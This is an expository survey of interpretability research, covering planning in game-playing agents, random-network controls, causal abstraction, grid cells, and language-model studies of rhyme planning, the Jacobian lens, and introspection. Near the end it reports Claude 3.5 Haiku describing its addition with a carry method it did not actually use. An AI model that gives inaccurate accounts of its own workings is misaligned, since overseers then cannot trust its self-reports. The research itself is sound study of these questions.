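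A good explanation should also predict how to repair a failure. The original network solves the 20-by-20 level but fails on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions because its paths fade after 10 to 15 squares. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned that stronger kernels would sustain longer paths. When they multiplied the weights that maintain the hidden state by a constant, the agent solved the 40-by-40 level. The factor is 1.4 in the main text but 1.2 in the appendix, which also shows a run at 1.4 in which the network gets stuck. The experiment supports their account of why paths fade, but it also shows that the repair is sensitive to the size of the factor.

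### Other networks and other tasks

The algorithm seems to recur across training runs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRCs from different random starting weights and labelled their channels automatically, by how well each channel predicted future moves. They found 28 to 36 planning channels in each new network, compared with 38 in the original using the same method. All four had forward and backward extension kernels, and most had competition between directions. The comparison covered only predictions and weights, so it does not show that altering the channels would have the same effects in the new networks. It also does not show that the task requires this algorithm, because all five networks share a design.

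A DRC with one layer and one update per move also has a decodable plan that improves with time, but it is worse at predicting distant moves. Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 study also examined a ResNet, a network with many layers and no hidden state. A probe decoded its future box movements about as well as the DRC's, with an F1 score of 84.5%. The ResNet computes its plan afresh at every move, so it cannot improve the plan by waiting, and it solves fewer of the harder levels. An agent can therefore have a decodable long-term plan that it cannot refine over time. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a ResNet and in a DRC that plays a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

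A blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, tries to extend the method to cooperation. Two agents with a DRC-like network have to reach separate goals through three corridors, and neither knows where the other is going. A probe on one agent's hidden state predicted the other's corridor no better than chance at the start (an F1 score of 0.34) but very well by the fifth step (0.90). By then, the other agent's position may have revealed its corridor, and the post reports no baseline that would rule this out. Adding the probe's vector slightly changed the next action's probabilities but not the agent's longer-term behaviour, so there is little evidence that the agent uses the information.

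The same post describes an attempt on the cooking game Overcooked, where the available agents compress the whole kitchen into a list of 64 numbers. Adding the vector for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points, but researchers couldn't specify which dish or where. In the DRC, they knew where to look for information about each square because the hidden state has the same layout as the board. Most agents, including those built on language models, don't have hidden states that match the layout of their environment.

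## Random controls and rival explanations of the same network

An untrained network cannot have learned a map or a plan, but an analysis may still find one in it. Take a single hidden unit that nobody has trained, in an agent walking east along a corridor. The unit receives an input of 1 for each step, and its rule is

h(t+1) = 0.9 h(t) + 1

The unit's activity is 4.1 after 5 steps, 6.5 after 10 and 8.8 after 20. A linear probe on this unit alone accounts for 93% of the variance in the agent's position over the first 20 steps. A researcher who analysed only a trained agent might attribute this information about position to training, though almost any slowly fading unit carries it.

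A null model guards against this mistake. It is a comparison system that lacks the claimed structure but otherwise resembles the network as closely as possible. The researcher runs the whole analysis on both, and only the difference between the results is evidence for the structure.

### The dead salmon and the microprocessor

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found regions of its brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations. They had tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 1,000 regions unrelated to the photographs and accepts any result with p < 0.05, about 50 will pass by chance. A stricter threshold removes most of these false positives.

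Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, exposed a problem that no threshold can fix. They applied popular neuroscience methods to a simulated processor from early home computers, which engineers understand completely. The chip ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. When they disabled its transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one of the games from starting. By the logic of many studies of brain damage, those that stopped only Donkey Kong would be "Donkey Kong transistors". But a transistor is a simple switch, and its role in the chip is not specific to any game.

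The game does fail without the transistor, so chance did not produce these effects. But we can't conclude from the failure what the transistor is for. The same applies to a unit whose removal stops an agent from reaching the cheese. The study also suggests a useful complement to the null model, which is to test a method on a system we already understand and see whether it recovers how that system works.

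### Tests that untrained networks pass

Méloux and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability methods can produce false findings, like the apparent brain activity once detected in a dead salmon. They gave 300 film reviews to BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. Some directions in its activations still correlated with whether a review was favourable, and a probe predicted this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. A random network still responds differently to "dreadful" and "delightful", so its activations retain traces of the words, and a probe can learn which traces go with a bad review.

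The researchers therefore propose comparing each result with the results from many randomised networks. If B is the number of these networks, then

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. They used 100 in each of three tests:

- For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
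- For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers beat the random networks.
- For the latitude and longitude of named places, the researchers used the language model Pythia-160M and randomised everything except its embeddings, the activations it first assigns to each token. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

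The first result does not show that BERT ignores sentiment, because the probes received an average over all the words in a review, which might reveal the sentiment even if the network does nothing with it. The third result shows that the choice of null model matters. The embeddings were already trained, so some of their geographical information is learned, and the comparison measures only what the later layers add.

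In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild another network's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a concept. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the layer had activations, with 32 features active at a time.

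To score the features, they sampled 100 from each autoencoder and had a second language model describe each one from examples of text that activated it. The model received new examples with certain words marked and had to use the description to identify the ones where the marked words activated the feature. The score was the AUC for this task.

The study compared the trained model with three random versions. One had the weights from before training. The other two had new weights drawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained embeddings. As a control, the trained model was given fresh noise in place of each word. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models.

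The descriptions of the random networks' features may well be accurate. If a feature responds to the word "river" and little else, "fires on river" is a correct description, but it describes the input text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Features of random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, whereas features of the trained network responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, a difference that the high scores did not reflect.

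The same may not hold for agents. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier chess study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on games than from random ones. They suggest that interpretable features are easy to find with text because a given word is rare and already has a meaning. A knight fork is also a useful concept, but it need not be rare.

An untrained network is harder to use as a control when the network drives an agent, because the untrained agent also behaves differently. If it wanders in one corner, the researcher is comparing two paths as well as two networks. It is better to feed the trained agent's observations to the untrained network. Wijmans and colleagues did roughly this when they led an untrained network along their blind agent's path. The random weights should also have a realistic scale, which matters for comparisons like Li and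 colleagues' between the cycles of trained and random recurrent networks.

### Causal abstraction

Random networks make decoding look like weak evidence, so a natural response is to rely on interventions instead. Causal abstraction is the most developed way of using interventions to test whether a network implements a stated algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network always have corresponding effects.

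Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c. The algorithm has one intermediate value, s = a + b. To test the hypothesis, the researcher uses an interchange intervention:

1. Run the algorithm on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record s = 9.
2. Run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), where s would normally be 3 and the output 6.
3. Replace s with 9 in the base run. The output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.
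4. Do the same in the network, by copying the activations that supposedly store s from the source run into the base run. The network should also output 12.

An output of 12 is encouraging, but a different algorithm makes the same prediction. If the network computes a + (b + c) and the copied activations store b + c, the source value is 11 and the output is 1 + 11 = 12. Changing the source to (4, 5, 7) separates the two hypotheses:

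| What the copied activations store | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 |
| The final sum | 15 | 16 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The network may not store s = a + b in any single unit. For example, one unit could hold s + c and another s − c, so that s is half their sum and c is half their difference. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. They replace one coordinate in the base run with its value from the source run, then convert back. If the activations are (6, 0) in the base run and (15, 3) in the source run, then s is 3 in the base run and 9 in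 the source run, and c is 3 in the base run. Changing s to 9 in the base run and converting back gives (12, 6), so a network that outputs its first unit outputs 12.

Nobody knows the right coordinates in advance, so researchers usually train the alignment map so that the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's. The method can go wrong at this step.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

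Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the alignment map, almost any network matches any algorithm for the task it performs. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
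- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions matter most. Suppose the adding network really computes a + (b + c). Its activations still identify the input (4, 5, 6), so a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input and make a + b one of its coordinates. After the swap, the map can convert the result into activations that make the network output 12, so the match is perfect even though the map has done the addition.

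To test whether researchers could learn such maps, Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a network must classify two pairs of items as alike or not. The pairs are alike if both contain matching items or neither does. A nonlinear map reached over 80% accuracy even with an untrained network. They also tested language models on sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm for this task has an intermediate value for the order in which the names appear. Nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models, which cannot do the task and so do not meet the theorem's last assumption.

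The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation requires only some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then ordinary objects implement far too many computations. David Chalmers and others answered that the mapping must also respect cause and effect. The theorem shows that this requirement is not enough, because the contrived maps meet it too.

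The result matters for cognitive claims because researchers often infer what an internal state represents from its role in an algorithm. If every maze-solving network implements route comparison under some mapping, then finding such a mapping for one network is no evidence that it compares routes.

### What would justify a restriction

One obvious response is to restrict the alignment map, usually to linear functions. As with linear probes, the argument is that a linear map finds information in a form the next layer could easily use. Sutter and colleagues' results partly fit this argument. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the names task around training step 3,000, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's, while a large nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear map but say they cannot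 formally justify the preference.

Requiring the map to be linear can also rule out algorithms that a network really uses. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that the networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction encoded the symbol's identity and whose length encoded its position. When a symbol occurs twice, both vectors lie along the same line, so a linear map cannot separate them.

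The best justification for restricting the maps seems to be prediction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) propose in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept any map as grounds for saying that a network implements an algorithm, but deny that every such claim explains much. Suppose a child can do the pairs task with shapes and faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also manage with arrows once she can tell "up" from "down". A contrived map fitted to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. On their view, the right restriction is whatever leads to explanations that predict new cases, and it may differ between kinds of network and task.

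Sutter and colleagues' own data support this. When they trained the nonlinear map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low. But this does not justify every ordinary use of the method, because the maps that did so well on untrained networks also worked on held-out test examples. The new cases have to differ from the training cases in some way that matters.

A linear map can mislead even in a fully trained network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give the example of a language model with an extra unit g that encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but has no outgoing connections. Suppose g is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". Another unit, n, is −0.5 for singular subjects, and the model writes "are" instead of "is" when n is positive. A linear map can use these coordinates:

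p = g + n
q = n − g

For "the man", p is −1.5 and q is 0.5. For "the woman", p is 0.5. Putting the woman's p into the man's run and converting back gives n = (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5, so the model now writes "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses g. The researchers call this a parasite feature, because it combines a direction that only distinguishes inputs with one that only affects outputs. They report finding such features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

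Changing g alone exposes the trick in this example, because the verb stays the same. Real networks rarely divide so neatly, but researchers can still check whether the direction that distinguishes the inputs has any effect by itself.

This problem is smaller for the strongest evidence from the chess and Sokoban networks, because it didn't rely on a map trained to produce the effect the researchers were looking for. Jenner and colleagues replaced the activations of whole squares in the chess network, and Taufeeque and colleagues altered individual channels in the Sokoban network.

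### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several explanations can also fit the same network without any contrived map. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that explanations of a network are not identifiable under common criteria, meaning that the criteria do not determine a single explanation. Several circuits, or parts of the network, reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

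Méloux and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. To test whether A alone is the circuit, a researcher sets B to zero, and the output still always equals X. The output also always equals X with B alone, and with both units together. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but leaves no way to choose between A and B.

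Different interventions resolve this case. When X is 1 and the researcher sets A to zero, the network still outputs 1 because of B, whereas a circuit containing only A would output 0. Setting B to zero rules out the circuit containing only B in the same way, so the pair is the only explanation left. The simplest explanation that fitted the original test was therefore incomplete, which is a reason to be cautious about preferring simple explanations of networks with a lot of redundancy. Leela's network seems to be redundant in this way, since cutting three features that carried the same information about a bishop barely changed its move.

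Several adequate explanations of the same network can be compatible. In the tiny network, A and B are each sufficient, and a problem arises only when a researcher reports one of them as the mechanism. Two algorithms that both match a network perfectly are harder to reconcile, especially if one evaluates outcomes and the other matches patterns. In that case, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all the explanations that fit and looking for interventions that would distinguish between them.

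### The grid-cell dispute

Research on navigation networks shows how a designer's choices can produce a structure that looks like a discovery. Grid cells are neurons in the brains of rats and other mammals. Each one fires when the animal is at any of many places that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Neuroscientists have long suspected that grid cells help animals keep track of their position as they move.

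Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Nature* in 2018 that about a quarter of the units in one layer of a trained recurrent network had developed grid-like patterns. The network received a simulated rat's speed and turns and had to output the activity of simulated place cells, which fire near one location, and head-direction cells. The researchers then built the network into a reinforcement-learning agent, which found its way to goals and took shortcuts. In 2019, Sorscher and colleagues published a mathematical theory of why trained networks develop grid-like patterns.

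The theory starts from the outputs that the network has to produce. Suppose the designer gives each simulated place cell a narrow bump of activity with a wider dip around it, by subtracting a broad Gaussian curve from a narrow one. Such a target contains waves of different lengths. If s₁ and s₂ are the widths of the two curves, the strength of the wave with spatial frequency k is

exp(−s₁²k²/2) − exp(−s₂²k²/2)

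The difference between two Gaussians with widths of 10 and 20 centimetres is strongest for waves about 65 centimetres long. A network with limited capacity does best to learn the strongest waves first. Three of these waves, at 60 degrees to one another, add up to a triangular lattice, and in the theory this combination works best when the units' activity cannot be negative. Doubling both widths doubles the wavelength, so by choosing the widths the designer has in effect chosen the grid's spacing. A single Gaussian does not have a strongest wavelength that would set the spacing in this way.

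Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged the wider conclusions in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained a very large number of networks with different architectures and settings. Most learned to track position, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended heavily on details such as the form of the simulated place cells, which the critics considered biologically implausible. The spacing of the grids depended on the widths chosen for those cells. They concluded that such models may reveal more about their designers' choices than about the function that grid cells serve.

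In *When and Why Grid Cells Appear or Not in Trained Path Integrators*, Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory had predicted this sensitivity. They argued that grids emerged reliably under the conditions the theory specifies and did not emerge where the theory predicted they would not. On this view, the share of all settings that produce grids is uninformative, because most of the settings never met those conditions.

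The defenders have a good point about robustness, because an effect that appears only under certain conditions is still lawful if someone can state the conditions. But if the grids depend on the form of the target as well as on the need to track position, their appearance is weak evidence that navigation in general requires them. The critics' main point therefore still holds, even though the networks' behaviour is no longer mysterious.

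The network also may not rely on the grid pattern. In a 2023 study in *iScience*, Lepperød and colleagues removed units from a trained navigation network and found that tracking position depended on a different group of units from those with the most grid-like activity. The simulated foragers' position code calls for similar caution, since their auxiliary objective also required a spatial output.

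### Checks before a cognitive claim

These cases support running the full analysis on untrained networks, including any search for the best layer or unit. If only the trained network is searched, it may score higher simply because more options were tried. Randomising the whole network tests whether training matters at all, while randomising a few layers tests what those layers contribute. Méloux and colleagues point out that these controls need not take much compute, because many null models require no retraining.

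Researchers should also repeat the training from several random seeds, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for Sokoban. Even five successes out of five are not conclusive, since a structure that forms in only 55% of training runs would still appear in all five about 5% of the time. The grid-cell dispute shows that varying the seed is not enough. If every run has the same targets, a structure that the targets impose will appear in all of them, so researchers should vary the targets and the architecture too.

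Held-out predictions should involve a real change of circumstances. An alignment map could be tested on new names or a new kind of item, and an agent on larger mazes or goals that the researcher did not use to find the mechanism. For example, Taufeeque and colleagues repaired the Sokoban network on a 40-by-40 level using their account of why long paths fade.

Finally, researchers should state the rival hypotheses before the experiment, along with a result that would count against each. Suppose the blind navigator's memory might contain either a map or a list of turns. A researcher could implant the memory in a second agent that starts halfway along the route, with its coordinates still measured from the original starting point. The second agent should continue sensibly from there if the memory contains a map, but begin with turns from the start of the journey if it contains a list. Researchers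 don't need to do this in exploratory work, as Méloux and colleagues accept, because the purpose of that work is to generate hypotheses. A researcher who finds a striking pattern by exploring should then test it on networks and situations that were not used to find it.

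## Plans, shared workspaces and self-reports in language models

Some of the best-known evidence of planning in language models comes from rhyming couplets. A model writes one token at a time, so it could select a rhyme only when it reaches the last word of the second line, or it could select the rhyming word first and then write a line that leads to it. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out which one it used.

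### The rabbit experiment

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers built a replacement model to trace where "rabbit" came from. Like the extra layers that Lin and colleagues trained for the chess network, it approximates the original with a large set of features, here 30 million. They then drew an attribution graph, which estimates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. They worked backwards from "rabbit" to the newline token between the two lines. There, before the model had written any of the second line, features for words that rhyme with "it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit".

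The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by altering Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model changed the words before the ending to suit "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had ended its line with "the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes.

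The changes earlier in the line are the most informative result, because the rest of the line would have stayed the same if the injection had only made "green" more likely as the last word. The interventions also worked only at the newline. Suppressing the planning features elsewhere had no effect, which is unsurprising because they are normally active only at the newline, but injecting "green" elsewhere had no effect either.

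A plan, as Bush and colleagues use the term, requires a sequence of future actions, so a single target word is closer to a goal than to a plan. The word is a good candidate for a represented goal because the same feature led to quite different lines in different poems. There is less evidence that the model evaluates its options. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, but the experiments do not show that the model compared the lines these words would lead to.

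We also don't know how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some. The 70% success rate measures how well an injected word controls the line, not how often the model chooses a word in advance.

### Mixed results in other models

*What's the plan?* (2026) tests for planning with much simpler methods that work on many models. Steering could change a model's rhyme, such as "-ight", or its answer to a question, such as "whale".

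*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports a partly negative result from tests on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models at more than ten sizes. A linear probe could decode the coming rhyme at the boundary between the lines, and did so better in larger models. But when Ma and Rui patched activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. In its early layers, the rhyme word of the first line had the causal influence, which moved to the line boundary around layer 30.

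These results are compatible, because steering shows that a model responds to a direction researchers add, while patching can show whether the model normally uses the information already present. A transformer can also rhyme without storing anything at the line boundary, because it can still attend to the first line's rhyme word when producing the rhyme. The first line largely determines the sound of the rhyme, so decoding that sound is weak evidence of a plan. Decoding whether the model will choose "rabbit" or "habit" would be stronger evidence.

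### The Jacobian lens

Researchers who use attribution graphs have to find and label the relevant features in each poem. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduced a tool that takes less work, the Jacobian lens. It lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, either immediately or later. It refines the logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues applied to the chess network.

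Let h_ℓ(t) be the activations at token t after layer ℓ, and h_final(t′) the last layer's activations at the same token or a later one. For each layer, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

over many pairs of tokens in 1,000 texts. This matrix indicates how a small change in layer ℓ typically affects the final activations. To read an activation, they apply the matrix and then the model's usual output step:

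word probabilities = softmax( W × norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ) )

W converts final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and norm rescales the activations first. Without the matrix J_ℓ, this would be the logit lens.

The averaging separates a general disposition to say a word from effects that depend on the context. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the later score of "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, for an average of 2. A push along a second direction raises it by 4 in the first text and lowers it by 4 in the second, for an average of 0. The lens associates only the first direction with "spider", although the second has a larger effect in each text.

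The lens provides one direction, or J-lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. There are more of these vectors than dimensions in the activations, so with enough of them one could build any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as everything one can build from a few J-lens vectors, typically no more than 25, with positive weights. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model they studied most, the J-space part never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Its contents were meaningful from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Before that the readings were mostly noise, and after that they mainly showed the next token.

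Unlike the alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues criticised, the lens has no parameters that researchers train until an experiment gives the expected result. But it picks out directions by their effect on the model's output, so changing the J-space should change that output. The claim that the model also reasons with these directions is more surprising.

### Five properties of a workspace

Global workspace theory is an account of conscious access in the brain. It holds that many specialised processes run in parallel, mostly unconsciously, and that information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity. The workspace then broadcasts it to the other processes. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the J-space has five corresponding properties:

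- Report: the model can name its contents on request.
- Directed modulation: instructions can bring a concept into it.
- Internal reasoning: it holds intermediate steps that the model never writes down.
- Flexible generalisation: many different operations can use the same content.
- Selectivity: routine processing does not depend on it.

To test self-report, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" vector with the "Rugby" vector, the model answered "Rugby". On its own, this is weak evidence that the model had thought of a sport earlier, since it might choose one only as it answers.

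A control shows that the J-space matters more for these answers than the rest of the activations. Without using the lens, the researchers found a direction for each concept by recording activations while asking the model to talk about that concept. They split this direction into its J-space part, which accounted for only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. They rescaled both parts to the same size and repeated the exchange with each. The new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the remainder.

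### From spider to ant

The best evidence for internal reasoning comes from questions with an unstated intermediate step. One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the lens at intermediate layers. The researchers then swapped the activations' coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" vectors, so that values of 5 and 1 would become 1 and 5, and left everything outside those two directions unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

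On 50 questions of this kind, swapping in a randomly chosen alternative produced the matching answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the spider example, the model made the mistake we would predict if it had taken the animal for an ant.

However, the "spider" vector might already partly encode "eight", in which case swapping it would have changed the answer directly. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers at different depths and compared the effects. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that later layers still had to compute the number of legs.

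They also repeated the experiment on 90 questions, using directions for the intermediate concepts that they had found without the lens. Swapping the J-space part of these directions changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they also held the J-space fixed, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through the J-space.

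The researchers also used the lens to find a planned rhyme. After the first line "The soldier marched into the night", the model ended the second line with "the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of that line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the ending became "morning light". As in the rabbit experiment, the replacement changed an earlier word as well as the rhyme.

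### Calculating while copying

To test directed modulation, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens partway through "crookedly". Early layers showed "arithmetic" and "math", and later layers showed "nine" and then "seven". The last few layers showed the rest of "crookedly", which the model wrote next.

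Neither number appears in the prompt or the copied sentence, so the model must have computed them. But this reading does not show that the model used "nine" to get "seven", since the calculation had no effect on the text it wrote. A different example is better evidence that the model works in steps. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. Activation patching confirmed that the corresponding layers mattered for the result.

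It is less clear how much control the models have over these contents. Without an instruction, the target concept or result almost never appeared in the lens. It often appeared when the prompt included an instruction to think about it, and sometimes when the instruction was to ignore it. But just mentioning a concept could have almost as strong an effect as an instruction to focus on it, so some of what looks like deliberate control may be a response to the words in the prompt.

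### Shared and bypassed information

To test flexible generalisation, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "France" for "China" in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. The same exchange led the model to give the right answer for China each time. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, however, exchanges succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the J-lens vectors may not match how it represents them.

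The tests of selectivity gave clearer results. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so information about the language must have reached its output by another route. The results were similar across eight passages.

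They also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The most extensive removal reduced accuracy to nearly zero on questions that require an intermediate step, but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

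This division is useful, but it does not give an independent definition of "automatic" processing. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it does not need the J-space, which would make selectivity true by definition. They acknowledge that they cannot yet predict which tasks will need the J-space.

The lens also outputs a list of words without the relations between them. If it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", we cannot tell from the list whether the model represents that spiders have eight legs. The list also doesn't show what Chalmers calls attitude, as distinct from content, so the word "fight" could belong to a plan, a memory or a rejected option. An intervention can sometimes settle such questions, as it did for the rhyme. Concepts without a single-token name are also hard to find with the lens.

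### Access and experience

Even if the J-space has all five properties, this would not show that the model has subjective experiences. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience. Gurnee and colleagues make claims about access consciousness and take no position on phenomenal consciousness.

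Their functional claim is also narrower than the full workspace theory. The brain's workspace is supposed to depend on recurrent connections, while a transformer passes information through its layers once for each token. The researchers have not identified separate specialised processes that compete to enter the J-space, either.

They did find something like "ignition", the sudden commitment to one interpretation that the theory predicts. They replaced the input for a country's name with a mixture of two countries and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activations changed gradually too. From about 38% of the way through the network, the activations stayed close to one country's pattern as the mixture changed, then switched sharply to the other's. This measurement did not use the lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at that depth. But thresholds are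 common in neural networks, as the one-bit memory showed, and do not by themselves indicate a workspace.

Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses from invited experts, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain that Anthropic was still revising its report during their exchanges with Jack Lindsey, partly in response to their queries. This makes their commentary closer to peer review than to an independent replication. *J-Space*, an explanatory article on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model. It concludes that the work demonstrates neither that Claude has subjective experiences nor that it lacks them.

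In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues removed part of the J-space while the model described its stream of consciousness, and its writing became more detached and mechanical. Other disturbances of the same size had little effect. The writing changed in the same way when the model described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support writing about experience in general, so the change does not show that the original self-descriptions were accurate.

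### When a model explains itself

Asking a model about its internal states is simpler, but a plausible answer may not describe what happened. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the results to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had probably learned this explanation from texts about how people add.

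A self-report is evidence about an internal state only if it depends on that state in the right way. Researchers can test this by changing the state and asking the model what it notices, as Jack Lindsey did in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found a direction for a concept such as "bread" by comparing the model's activations with and without the concept. Then he told the model that he might inject a "thought" into its activations, added the direction to them on some trials, and asked whether the model detected a thought and what the thought was about.

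The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed the injection and named the concept in only about 20% of trials. In the successful trials, the model said that it detected something before its own text could have revealed the injection, so the information must have come from its activations. Later in an answer, a model could instead notice that it keeps mentioning bread, since an injection makes it more likely to talk about the concept, and infer that someone has tampered with it. Lindsey cautions that other details in the answers, such as the description of a thought as "overly intense", may be made up.

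### Detection without identification

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models with 821 concepts. They injected each concept at several layers and strengths and counted only coherent answers. The first two columns give the rates at the best layer for each measure, averaged over strengths:

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the concept | False alarms without injection |
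|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The absence of false alarms is less conclusive than it looks. A model with a false-alarm rate of 5% would have about a 21% chance of producing none in 30 trials. More importantly, these trials involved no injection, so they do not show whether an injection makes the model more willing to agree with strange claims in general.

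Lederman and Mahowald also tested for this. With a strong injection at one of its best layers, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It answered yes more often to the real question about injected thoughts, so a tendency to say yes does not explain the whole effect at that layer. At many other layers, however, the models were just as likely to report an injection in another model, about which they had no evidence, as in themselves.

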